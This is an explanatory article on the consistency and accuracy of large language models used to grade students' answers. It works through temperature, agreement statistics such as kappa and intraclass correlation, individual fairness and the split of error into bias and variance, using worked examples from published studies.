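# Consistency of LLM graders on similar answers, and how it differs from accuracy

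## How an LLM grades an answer and what its scores are compared with

Researchers have worked on automatic scoring of students' writing since the 1960s. For most of that time, engineers chose measurable features of a text, such as grammar errors or keywords, and fitted a statistical model to predict human marks from them. An LLM grader is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, used to score answers. It doesn't require either step. A teacher or an exam board can describe the task in ordinary language, supply the answer, and get a score back.

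People want an LLM grader to be consistent on similar answers, so that two students who make the same points in different words get the same score. They also want it to be accurate, which in practice means that its scores match those of competent human markers. A grader can be consistent without being accurate, or accurate without being consistent. Many published "consistency" figures measure neither quality, because they come from scoring the same answer twice. To tell these measures apart, readers need to know how a grader arrives at a score and where the "right" scores come from.

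### From answer to score

A two-point biology question might be, "Which gases does a plant take in and give off during photosynthesis?" Under its rubric (the written criteria for awarding points), an answer gets one point for carbon dioxide going in and one for oxygen coming out. A student writes, "It uses CO2 and lets out oxygen."

To score an answer, a program puts the question, the rubric and the answer into one block of text, called the prompt, adds an instruction, and sends it to the model. The instruction can be very short. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) used a single generic instruction, "Mark the student's answer using the mark scheme provided," for mock versions of the exams that most English pupils sit at 16, in subjects from creative writing to chemistry. The model had to reply with one whole number in a fixed machine-readable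 format, and the program stored that number as the mark.

Other prompts include more instructions or examples. In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 score essays from tests such as the GRE and TOEFL and give three reasons after each score. Their prompt also added a rule that wasn't in the rubric, which was to give a 0 to any answer that would frustrate a high school English teacher. An LLM generates text in order, so reasons written after the score cannot have influenced it, and content experts judged the reasons accurate for only 65% of the responses they reviewed. *S-GRADES* (Seuti and Ray Choudhury, 2026), a benchmark that pools 14 grading data sets, puts a role ("expert evaluator"), step-by-step instructions and worked examples before the student's answer.

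None of these set-ups trains the model on human marks for the question being graded. Casabianca and colleagues point out that this removes a link to human ratings, which older scoring engines were built to predict. Those engines also always return the same score for the same measured features, whereas an LLM may not.

This happens because an LLM produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token and then drawing one of them. At the point where the score goes, the likely tokens are digits. Suppose that for the answer above the model gives "2" a probability of 0.7 and "1" a probability of 0.3. The temperature setting changes these probabilities before the draw by raising each one to the power of 1 divided by the temperature and rescaling the results to sum to one. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay the same, and two separate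 requests return the same score 58% of the time. At 0.5 the probabilities become about 0.84 and 0.16, and the two requests match 74% of the time. At 0 the program always takes the most likely token, which here is "2".

A low temperature therefore makes this one answer's score more consistent across repeated gradings, but it doesn't bring the score of a differently worded answer any closer to it. If the model gave "1" a probability of 0.55 for another student's "CO2 in, O2 out", the two answers would get different scores every time at temperature 0.

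Even at temperature 0, an LLM may not give the same answer the same score every time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns developers that results "will not be fully deterministic" at that setting. Casabianca and colleagues found that, at temperature 0, a fine-tuned Llama model repeated its scores exactly but GPT-4 did not.

Some newer models also no longer let users change the temperature. Any value other than the default returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026), and can do so on Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). On OpenAI's developer forum, the thread *GPT-5 models* reproduces an error message stating that only the default of 1 is allowed. A table that users compiled in another thread there, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, suggests that this restriction applies to OpenAI's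 reasoning models generally, except GPT-5.2 with reasoning off. The advice to "set the temperature to 0", common in the grading literature, therefore mostly applies to older models. Seuti and Ray Choudhury, for instance, ran GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout at 0.1.

### Where the "right" scores come from

The reference score is the score a study treats as correct. It usually comes from one or more human markers, and some studies produce it more carefully than others.

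England's exam boards are more careful than most in setting the marks they compare examiners against. Before marking starts, senior examiners pick some real answers and agree a "definitive" mark for each. The boards then mix these answers, unannounced, into other examiners' work, where they typically make up about 5% of the load, and compare the examiners' marks with the definitive ones. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, in *Marking consistency metrics*, a report for the exams regulator Ofqual, analysed 16.4 million marking events, nearly all of this kind. They had to assume that the definitive mark was correct, but they acknowledge that it may sometimes be wrong, most obviously when most examiners agree on a different mark. An answer may also have several legitimate marks, but the boards' systems record only one. They estimate that the probability of a candidate getting the definitive grade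 for a whole qualification ranges from 0.96 in one mathematics qualification to 0.52 in one English language and literature qualification.

Ofqual treats some of this as unavoidable. *Review of quality of marking in exams* (2013) calls a mark an approximation of the candidate's "true" score, and *Opportunities for improving quality of marking* separates questions that have a single right mark from those where expert examiners can legitimately differ. The photosynthesis question seems to have a single right mark. It is also worth only two points, and *Estimation of inter-rater reliability* (2013) found that markers agree more the lower an item's maximum mark. But a student might write, "It takes in the air we breathe out and gives us back oxygen." The rubric doesn't specify whether "the air we breathe out" earns the carbon dioxide point, and two sensible biology teachers could disagree.

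Padó and Padó (2021), in *Determinants of grader agreement*, compared pairs of human grades in six collections of short answers, most of them one to three sentences long. They counted a disagreement only when the two grades differed by at least half of the available points. Even so, the graders disagreed on about 4% of answers to questions from the US immigration quiz, 10% in a large set of American school answers in science and English, and 23% in a set from a German university programming class. Graders agreed more often on shorter answers and on correct ones. Agreement can be much lower on longer responses. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters scored students' critical online reasoning criterion by criterion. They reached at least tentatively acceptable agreement on 32 of 72 criteria in medicine and 5 of 31 in economics.

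Some widely used reference scores don't show how much human graders disagree. Padó and Padó left out the data from a 2013 research competition, which includes the popular SciEntsBank set of science answers, because each answer has only one grade, so there is no way to tell how often a second grader would have differed. They also left out a well-known computer science set whose two graders had been quite inconsistent, probably because they had no rubric. Both sets are in S-GRADES, which calls the human score "ground truth".

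Errors in the reference scores limit what an accuracy figure can mean. If one reference score in ten is wrong, a flawless grader will match only 90% of them. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* similarly points out that a model that rated more accurately than the human raters would agree with them less.

### Exact agreement and kappa

The simplest statistic is exact agreement, the proportion of cases in which two markers give the same mark. *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement*, from the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, relies on it. Its weakness is that it includes agreement that would occur by chance. If nearly every student earns full marks, two markers can agree nearly always by giving full marks without reading the answers.

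Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement to be expected by chance, and divides by the most that could have been gained over chance:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose an LLM grader and a human marker both score 100 answers to the photosynthesis question, with these invented results:

| | LLM gives 0 | LLM gives 1 | LLM gives 2 | Total |
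|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human gives 0 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Human gives 1 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 30 |
| Human gives 2 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 20 | 35 | 45 | 100 |

The diagonal holds 15 + 20 + 40 = 75 of the 100 answers, so exact agreement is 0.75. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the two sets of scores kept the same totals but were independent. Both scores would be 0 with probability 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, both 1 with probability 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105, and both 2 with probability 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225, for a total of 0.37. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37), or about 0.60.

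Kappa's correction for chance agreement can be large. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, two human reviewers judged 200 yes-or-no rubric criteria on LLM-written answers. They agreed on 94.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.82. By the kappa formula, these figures mean that they would have agreed on about 69% by chance alone.

Plain kappa treats a one-point disagreement the same as a ten-point one. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the usual statistic in essay scoring, weights each disagreement by the square of its size. On the 0–2 scale, a two-point gap has a weight of 1 and a one-point gap has a weight of 0.25. QWK is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected weighted disagreement. In the table, 25 of the 100 pairs of scores differ by one point and none differ by two, so the observed value is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. By chance, 44% of pairs would differ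 by one point and 19% by two, so the expected value is 0.25 × 0.44 + 0.19 = 0.30. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.0625/0.30, or about 0.79. On a conventional scale that Fox and colleagues cite, 0.41–0.60 is "moderate" agreement and 0.61–0.80 is "substantial", so agreement on the same 100 pairs is "moderate" by plain kappa and "substantial" by QWK.

QWK can also be fairly low when most scores are close. Casabianca and colleagues compared GPT-4 with e-rater, an older feature-based engine, on 246 TOEFL responses marked from 1 to 5. The two gave the same score to 50% of responses and were one point apart on another 47%. But 3s and 4s made up about 80% of GPT-4's scores and 89% of e-rater's, so scores within a point of each other were likely even by chance, and QWK was only 0.54. For comparison, paired human examiners reached 0.84 in maths, 0.69 in the sciences and 0.65 in English in the study by Fox and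 colleagues, which used mock exams from their own company, Medly AI.

The property these formulas measure depends on which two sets of scores are compared. Comparing an LLM's scores with reference scores measures accuracy. Comparing two runs of one LLM on identical answers measures repeat consistency, and comparing two different LLMs on the same answers measures between-model consistency. The GPT-4 and e-rater comparison is close to this last kind. Measuring similar-answer consistency requires scores for pairs of differently worded answers that deserve the same mark.

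### High correlation, few identical scores

Correlation is a looser measure than any of these. The Pearson coefficient measures how well a straight line relates two sets of scores, so a constant gap between them doesn't lower it. If one grader gives three essays 5, 7 and 9 out of ten and a stricter one gives them 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is 1 even though exact agreement is zero.

Studies that score each answer several times often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than noise between runs or raters. Of its several versions, ICC(3,1) describes a single run and ICC(3,k) describes the average of k runs. ICC(3,k) is always higher when the ICC is positive, because averaging reduces noise. In their standard form, both ignore constant differences in severity, much as the Pearson coefficient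 does.

Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, show how much consistency statistics can differ. They had three models score the same 996 SciEntsBank answers three times each. The models are identified only as GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen, and the description of the method gives no version numbers. For GPT, the intraclass correlation was 0.977 for the average of the three runs, ICC(3,k), and 0.935 for a single run, ICC(3,1), yet two runs gave the same score to only 36% of answers on average.

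Exact agreement between runs can be low even when the ICC is high. Each score was the mean of five ratings from 0 to 4, so if the ratings were whole numbers, a one-point change in one of them moved the mean by 0.2 and broke the match. The average gap between runs was only 0.24 points, while the answers ranged from irrelevant to fully correct. An ICC(3,1) of 0.935 implies run-to-run noise about a quarter as large as the spread among answers, which is enough to prevent most exact matches but too little to change the ranking much. DeepSeek's ICC(3,k) was only slightly higher, at 0.992, but its exact agreement was double, at 72%. The two models therefore look about equally repeatable by ICC, but the difference in exact agreement would matter to a student one point short of a pass.

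### Reliability, construct and validity

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which three American professional bodies publish jointly, defines the testing profession's terms for these matters. Zhao and Li build on it, as do Casabianca and colleagues.

Reliability is the consistency of scores across a relevant source of variation, such as the choice of marker for a human-marked exam. For an LLM grader, Zhao and Li name repeated runs and the choice of model as sources, and a student's wording is another candidate. Saying that a grader is reliable is therefore incomplete without specifying the source of variation.

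A construct is the knowledge or skill that a test is meant to measure. For the photosynthesis question, it could be recall of two gases or an understanding of how plants exchange gases with the air, and the rubric alone does not show which. Testers use the term "construct-irrelevant variance" for score differences that come from anything else, such as spelling or fluent English.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of the scores. It is a property of the interpretation, so the same score of 2 out of 2 may be good evidence that a student can name the gases but poor evidence that she could explain why a plant needs them. Following the *Standards*, Casabianca and colleagues sort the evidence into five types, including test content, the process by which a response becomes a score, and the consequences of using the result. They place both the repeatability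 of LLM scores and agreement with human markers under a single type, the internal structure of the test.

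## What it means to score similar answers consistently

In *Grade Like a Human*, Xie, Niu and colleagues (2024) set two requirements for automatic grading. An answer should get the same score in separate grading sessions, and similar answers should get similar scores. They blamed failures on the randomness of LLMs and on hallucination, a model's tendency to produce statements with no basis in its input. They also noted that existing systems graded each answer on its own, so they could not check one student's score against another's.

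The second requirement depends on what "similar" means, which their statement of it doesn't specify. One of their sample prompts contains students' answers about a register, a small store inside a processor. One student writes that its final value is −1, and another that the value changes from 0 to −1. If the question asks only for the final value, these answers are similar. If the rubric also gives a point for the starting value, the second student earns a point that the first doesn't.

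### Three kinds of consistency

The first requirement is repeat consistency and the second is similar-answer consistency. A third property, between-model consistency, means that different models give the same answer the same score. A grader can have any one of these without the other two.

Take the photosynthesis question again, with one point for carbon dioxide going in and one for oxygen coming out. "It uses CO2 and lets out oxygen" and "CO2 in, O2 out" both deserve 2. Suppose four graders score both answers on two days, with these invented results:

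| Grader | First answer, Monday | First answer, Tuesday | Second answer, Monday | Second answer, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

P has only repeat consistency, since it always gives the first student 2 and the second student 1. Q gives the two students the same score on each day, but scores both a point lower on Tuesday. R and S agree with each other on all four scores, but neither repeats its own scores or gives the two students the same score on either day.

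Q's pattern requires something that shifts all the scores in a session together, such as a changed prompt or a model update. If a program sends each answer in its own request and nothing else changes, the random draws are independent, so poor repeat consistency limits similar-answer consistency. In the earlier temperature example, an answer had a 0.7 chance of a 2 and a 0.3 chance of a 1. If two students' answers both have those chances, the grader treats the students identically, but their scores match only 58% of the time, which is also how often either answer would get the same score if graded twice. For any two answers graded independently, the match rate can't exceed the geometric mean of their repeat rates.

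Making a grader more consistent when it rescores the same answer can still make it less consistent across similar answers. If the second answer's chance of a 2 is only 0.45, the two students' scores differ 52% of the time at temperature 1 but, as in the earlier example, every time at temperature 0.

Different models can also score the same work very differently even when each model's scores change little on repeat grading. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, graded the same AI-written projects against a 26-item rubric. When one model graded the same first draft three times, its highest and lowest scores were 6 percentage points apart on average. When different models graded the same set of drafts, the most generous model's average score was 28 points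 higher than the harshest model's. Six of the seven mostly agreed on which projects were better, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.99, so those six differed more in how harshly they graded than in how they ranked the projects.

Zhao and Li found a much smaller gap on students' short science answers. GPT gave an average score of 2.16 out of 4 and Qianwen gave 1.99, and the intraclass correlation across their three models was 0.90. Neither study compared the scores of differently worded answers that deserved the same mark.

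Authors often use "consistency" for just one of these properties, or for a different one. AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, defines it as matching scores when the AI grades the same papers in separate sessions. Claude Opus 4.6 graded 15 handwritten exams twice, a week apart, and the intraclass correlation was 0.96. Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024), in *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, tested GPT-3.5 and several small open models on two properties. "Self-consistency" was agreement among five scores for the same text, and "inter-scale consistency" was agreement between scores on different scales, such as 5-point and 10-point. A model could do well on all of these measures and still give different marks to two students who made the same points.

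### A strict form and a graded form

In the strict sense, a grader scores similar answers consistently if it gives the same score to all answers that meet the same rubric criteria. The gap between the highest and lowest scores within such a group shows how inconsistent the grader is. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) use the same construction in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* to study the confidence that LLMs assign to their own answers. They group answers that have the same meaning and measure the spread of confidence within each group.

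The strict form doesn't cover answers that are close but not equivalent, which are common on longer questions. The graded form does:

|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L · d(a, b)

The left side is the gap between the two scores. On the right, the distance d(a, b) measures how much the answers differ in ways that should affect the score, and the constant L is the largest score gap allowed per unit of that distance. Suppose each criterion is worth one point, d counts the criteria that only one answer meets, and L is 1. Answers that differ on one criterion can then be at most one point apart. Answers that meet the same criteria have d = 0 and must get equal scores, so the strict form is a special case of the graded one.

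This inequality comes from research on discrimination by automated systems. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, argued that a system that classifies people, such as university applicants, should treat similar people similarly, a principle now called individual fairness. Their condition is D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y), where x and y are two people, Mx is the set of probabilities the system assigns to the possible outcomes for x, and D is a distance between two such sets. They use no separate constant, since d can include it. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, give the version with an explicit constant and a local version that applies only to pairs within a chosen distance of each other.

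Because Dwork and colleagues compare probabilities rather than outcomes, their condition can apply to a grader whose scores vary from run to run. The simplest D they consider is half the sum of the differences in the probability of each score. The two answers with chances of 0.7 and 0.45 of getting a 2 are 0.25 apart at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 they are 1 apart, the maximum. Two answers that each have a 0.7 chance of a 2 are at distance zero and satisfy the condition, although the students' scores differ 42% of the time. An exam board that reports one score per student has good reason to apply the condition to the reported scores as well, since the student who got the 1 might not think that equal odds were fair enough.

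Neither version gives a way to find the distance d. Dwork and colleagues call justifying this distance one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They want it to be specific to the task, public and open to revision, and they expect that a regulator or other outside body would typically set it. A published mark scheme comes fairly close to meeting these conditions.

### What makes two answers similar?

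Consider three answers to the photosynthesis question:

- Model answer: "The plant takes in carbon dioxide and gives off oxygen."
- Paraphrase: "It uses CO2 and lets out oxygen."
- Swapped answer: "The plant takes in oxygen and gives off carbon dioxide."

The model answer and the paraphrase each deserve 2 points, and the swapped answer deserves 0. A useful measure of similarity should put the paraphrase close to the model answer and the swapped answer far from both.

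Counting shared words makes the swapped answer look closer to the model answer than the paraphrase does. The swapped answer contains exactly the same ten words as the model answer, while the paraphrase shares only "and" and "oxygen" with it, out of 15 different words between them. This problem is common because people can reverse a statement by changing very little of it, but restating it means replacing most of the words. In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) give the example of "The snake bites the tiger", which has the same words as "The tiger bites the snake" but few in common with its own paraphrase, "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent." In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) measured overlap with the original text as shared words divided by all the different words in the pair. In the texts he examined, overlap averaged about 0.72 for natural reversals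 and 0.06 for full rewrites that kept the meaning.

A second option is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts. Texts with related meanings tend to get similar embeddings. Software usually measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Frias tested nine embedding set-ups on 20 texts, comparing a version that reversed each text's meaning with a faithful rewrite. In all 180 comparisons, the reversal's embedding was closer to the original's than the rewrite's was. One pair, instructions to withhold and to administer a study drug, had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

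Word overlap explains much of this result. When Frias held overlap equal, the pattern disappeared or went the other way, and the two best set-ups separated reversals from paraphrases fairly well, scoring 0.79 to 0.90 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So embeddings carry some information about meaning. But word overlap varies between student answers, and the best cutoff between "similar" and "different" shifted with the overlap, so no single cutoff worked well. Frias also tested a component of LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building LLM applications, that accepts an answer as correct if its embedding is close enough to that of a reference answer. It accepted between 43% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding. The tests used small sets of texts from a single project, none of them student answers. Still, the photosynthesis answers fit the pattern that embeddings handle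 badly, and the swapped answer's embedding would probably be closer to the model answer's than the paraphrase's would be.

The third option is to compare which rubric criteria the answers meet. The model answer and the paraphrase meet both criteria, and the swapped answer meets neither. This sorts all three correctly, but only because someone has already decided that "uses" means "takes in" and that the direction of each gas is essential. The second decision depends on the question, because the swapped answer would be correct for respiration.

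Recording which criteria an answer meets shows the grader's decisions about what counts, but the grader still has to make them. In *AutoSCORE*, Wang, Ding and colleagues argue that without a check of each criterion, it is unclear whether LLM graders apply the same standards to similar responses. They have a model list the parts of an answer that match the rubric before scoring it. In their example, a student draws a conclusion about which plastic stretches most and suggests improving the experiment by stating the type of plastic in each sample and the weight on each clamp. The model lists the conclusion and the suggestion about weight, but not the one about plastic, so the answer scores 2 out of 3. It would score 3 if the suggestion about plastic also counted. Whether this answer is similar to another student's therefore depends on whether naming the plastic is an improvement, and teachers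 could reasonably disagree about that.

Researchers who skip this judgement can mistake good grading for inconsistency. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, used a program to replace words in student answers with supposed synonyms and had Qwen 2.5-72B grade both versions. One student had answered a question about closing a switch in a circuit with "The motor will go on." The program changed this to "The alarm will go off," and the model changed its verdict from correct to incorrect. Deng and colleagues list this as a consistency failure, though they note that the edit changed the meaning and the model was right to reject the new answer. Synonym edits reduced accuracy more than any other kind of edit they tried, and at least some of that drop came from edits that changed the meaning.

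Another of their examples is harder to classify. The program garbled a correct answer about the hardness of topaz, and the model rejected it because the student had supposedly named quartz, which the answer never mentions. The stated reason was clearly wrong, but it is less clear whether the garbled sentence still deserved the mark. Until that is decided, we can't tell whether the two versions were similar answers.

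### Chains of small edits

It may still seem reasonable to require that a very small change in wording, such as a single word, never changes the score. But consider these answers:

1. "Plants take in CO2 and give off oxygen." (2 points)
2. "Plants take in CO2 and give off CO2." (1 point)
3. "Plants take in oxygen and give off CO2." (0 points)

Each answer differs from the one before by one word. If answers one word apart must always get the same score, the first must score the same as the second and the second the same as the third, so a fully correct answer must score the same as a fully wrong one. The argument extends to every possible answer, because anyone can turn one text into any other by replacing, adding or deleting one word at a time, so a grader could follow the rule only by giving every answer the same score. Many steps in a longer chain would be gibberish that no student would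 write, but students could plausibly write all three sentences above.

The graded form doesn't solve this if d is the number of changed words. The correct scores fall by 2 points over two edits, so L must be at least 1. But setting L to 1 also allows a grader to take a point off for writing "O2" instead of "oxygen". If L is less than 1 and scores are whole numbers, a one-word edit can't change the score, and the original problem returns. The local version that Zhao and Ng describe has the same difficulty, because every step in the chain is between close neighbours. They warn that too large a cutoff can link cases that aren't meaningfully similar, and even a cutoff of one word does this when distance is measured in changed words.

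Comparing answers by the criteria they meet avoids the problem, because if a meets the same criteria as b, and b the same as c, then a meets the same criteria as c. This isn't true of being one word apart. At the first step in the chain, the answer loses the point for oxygen, so it no longer counts as similar to the one before it and the grader can lower the score.

### Contrast pairs

Each step in that chain is a contrast pair: two answers with nearly the same words that deserve different scores. The model answer and the swapped answer form another, as do the motor and the alarm. Contrast pairs matter because the strict and graded forms limit how far apart scores can be but never require them to differ, so a grader that gives every answer a 1 satisfies both. Dwork and colleagues note that a system can likewise always meet their own condition by treating everyone identically.

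Real systems can look consistent for much the same reason. Of the graders Alexander tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash most often gave a final draft the same score all three times, in 33% of cases. He attributes this to its scores being at the maximum, since it gave full marks to about half of the projects it graded. Matta and colleagues found something similar when asking a Qwen model how confident it was in its answers. Rewording the question changed the stated confidence by only 0.025 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, because the stated confidence was nearly always close to 1. It was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

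A workable definition of similar-answer consistency must therefore start with a rubric-based judgement of which answers are equivalent. The grader under test can't make that judgement. If it did, a grader that always misread "CO2" would judge answers containing it to be different from the model answer, and scoring them differently would count as consistent. Equivalent answers must then get the same score, or nearly the same if the scale is fine enough for small gaps not to matter. In contrast pairs, the better answer must score higher. The two answers in each pair must deserve different totals, since answers can meet different criteria and still earn the same number of points. For example, under the rubric for the plastics question, a student can earn 2 points with a conclusion and one improvement, or with two improvements and no conclusion.

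A consistency test doesn't help in choosing a grader if a grader that gives every answer a 1 can pass it. The contrast requirement rules out such a grader, although it is perfectly consistent in the ordinary sense of the word, and telling good answers from bad could fairly be called a matter of accuracy. The requirement is still weaker than accuracy, since it concerns only which answer in a pair scores higher. Where half points are allowed, a grader could meet it by giving every answer half the points it deserves.

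Even so, current models can fail it. Alexander took one high-scoring project, added seven faults to it one at a time, and had each of the seven models grade every copy. Only one fault, the use of simulated data, changed the scores substantially.

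## Why consistency does not imply accuracy, and what each says about the other

Suppose ten similar answers all deserve the same score, t, and a grader gives them an average score of m. The grader is accurate if its scores are close to t, and consistent if they are close to each other, and therefore to m. Because m can be far from t, a consistent grader can be inaccurate.

### Two parts of a grader's error

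Casabianca and colleagues list mean squared error among the usual accuracy measures for automated scores. For this group, it is the average of the squared gaps between the scores and t. Each gap has two parts, one from the score x to the group's average and one from that average to t:

x − t = (x − m) + (m − t)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)². The middle term disappears when we average over the group, because deviations from an average sum to zero. What remains is:

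mean squared error = (m − t)² + variance of the scores

Consistency concerns only the variance. The other term is the squared bias, and the scores alone can't reveal it because it depends on t.

Here are three invented graders scoring ten similar answers, each worth 1 point out of 2:

| Grader | Scores | Average | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten 2s | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
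| B | one 0, eight 1s, one 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | five 1s, five 2s | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A is perfectly consistent and gets every score wrong. B is less consistent, but it gets eight of the ten right and its mean squared error is a fifth of A's. Suppose someone rewrites C's prompt to make C more consistent. A consistency test would show the same improvement whether C then gave every answer a 1 or every answer a 2, but its error would fall to 0 in the first case and double to 1 in the second.

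The same algebra applies when a grader scores one answer many times, except that the variance then measures repeat consistency. Averaging several runs reduces the variance but not the bias. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score the same essays three times each and concluded that "replication sharpens a biased estimate." *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B had high repeat consistency but agreed only weakly with human ratings. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found high repeat consistency alongside a strong bias towards answers in a particular position.

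### What disagreement proves

Consistent scores may all be wrong, but inconsistent scores can't all be right. If two answers deserve the same score and get different ones, at least one of the two scores is wrong. Take 100 such pairs, or 200 answers. If the scores differ in 20 of the pairs, at least 20 of the 200 scores are wrong, which is an error rate of at least 10%. In general, if D is the share of pairs with different scores and e is the share of scores that are wrong, then:

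D ≤ 2e

The two sides of the inequality are equal when every mismatched pair contains exactly one wrong score and every matched pair contains none. If D is 0, the inequality only requires e to be at least 0, so full agreement does not establish how accurate the scores are.

This test doesn't need reference scores, only a judgement that the two answers are equivalent. When the same answer is graded repeatedly, even that judgement is unnecessary.

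Comparing scores across a larger group of similar answers can reveal a higher minimum error rate than comparing them in pairs. Suppose a grader gives six of ten similar answers a 2 and the other four a 1. Only one of those scores can be correct, so at least four of the ten are wrong, an error rate of at least 40%. The scores differ in 24 of the 45 possible pairs, which by itself shows only that the error rate is at least 27%.

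On a fine scale, the size of the disagreements matters more than their number. The gap between two scores can't exceed the sum of their distances from t, so the average error is at least half the average gap. In Zhao and Li's study, two runs of an unspecified GPT model gave the same answer different scores 64% of the time, so at least 32% of the scores were wrong if any difference from t counts as wrong. But the average gap was only 0.24 points on a scale from 0 to 4, so we can conclude only that the average error was at least 0.12 points.

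A grader's error rate also limits how often it can disagree with itself on similar answers, because similar answers, as defined by a rubric, always share a correct score. A grader with an error rate of 5% can disagree with itself on at most 10% of similar pairs, and a perfectly accurate grader must be perfectly consistent. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) describes giving similar inputs the same output as "orthogonal to accuracy". That claim holds for the paper's definition of similarity, which can link cases with different correct labels, but not for the rubric's.

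Low accuracy puts no useful limit on inconsistency. At an error rate of 50%, D can be anything up to 100%. Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*, gave 24 older models simple logic questions in four versions. Most models were close to the 51% baseline, and with a few exceptions their performance did not change significantly between versions. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it sounds, because a model could get one half of the questions right in the first version and the other half right in the second, with the same accuracy. Their significance test would not detect this, because it compares how many questions a model gets right only in one version with how many it gets right only in the other, and these numbers would be equal.

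Both directions of the argument assume that each answer has one correct score. Suppose two students gave the earlier answer about "the air we breathe out", which may or may not earn the carbon dioxide point, and got different scores. They would have reason to complain, but it would be hard to say which score was wrong.

Researchers also measure accuracy against reference scores that may themselves be inconsistent. Suppose human markers gave different scores to 10% of similar pairs. A grader that matched every human score would give different scores to the same 10%. One that matched 95% of the human scores could give different scores to as many as 20% of the pairs, since each error could fall in a different pair, adding another 10%.

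### A grader that gives everyone the same mark

A grader that gives every answer the same score is perfectly consistent, but its accuracy depends on how many answers deserve that score. Suppose it gives every answer to the photosynthesis question a 2. The human marker gave a 2 to 50 of the 100 answers in the earlier table, so this grader would agree with the human half the time, with a kappa of 0. In other classes, its accuracy could range from 0% if nobody deserved a 2 to 100% if everyone did.

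Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* that if cases vary continuously and the possible outcomes are separate steps, such as whole marks, only a rule that gives every case the same outcome satisfies the graded form of consistency. This result is the continuous counterpart of the chain of one-word edits.

### The square-root limit

Psychometrics has an older result about reliability and accuracy: a score's correlation with an outside criterion, such as a later exam result, can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. This follows from Spearman's attenuation formula, which *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives in this form:

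correlation of X and Y = correlation of their true scores × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Here X could be an LLM's scores and Y a teacher's. Neither the correlation of the true scores nor the reliability of Y can exceed 1, so the correlation of X and Y can't exceed the square root of X's reliability. If X's reliability is 0.81, the correlation can be at most 0.9, and if it is 0.49, at most 0.7. If X's reliability is 1, the correlation can have any value, including zero.

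In this theory, an answer's "true score" is the average score it would get over endless repetitions of the measurement, which can differ from the correct score. If a grader always gives the swapped answer ("The plant takes in oxygen and gives off carbon dioxide") 2 points, the answer's true score from that grader is 2, although it deserves 0. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in true scores, so a mistake the grader always makes doesn't count as error.

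The limit also assumes that the LLM's random errors are unrelated to the true scores and to the errors in the criterion. The second condition fails if a teacher sees the LLM's scores before marking and copies them. The teacher's marks then contain the LLM's random errors, and the two sets of scores correlate perfectly even if the LLM's reliability is only 0.5.

A grader can be biased even when its correlation with the teacher is near the limit set by its consistency. In AlGhamdi's study, two gradings by Claude Opus 4.6 had an intraclass correlation of 0.96, which implies a limit of about 0.98. On a separate set of 20 exams, the model's correlation with the teacher was 0.97, yet its marks averaged 0.68 out of 20 higher than the teacher's.

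Reliability also depends on how much the answers differ. Suppose a grader's random errors have a variance of 0.25. In a class whose true scores have a variance of 1, its reliability is 1/1.25, or 0.8. In a more uniform class, whose true scores have a variance of 0.25, it is 0.5. The upper limit on the correlation between the grader's scores and other measures falls from 0.89 to 0.71, even though its random errors are just as large in both classes.

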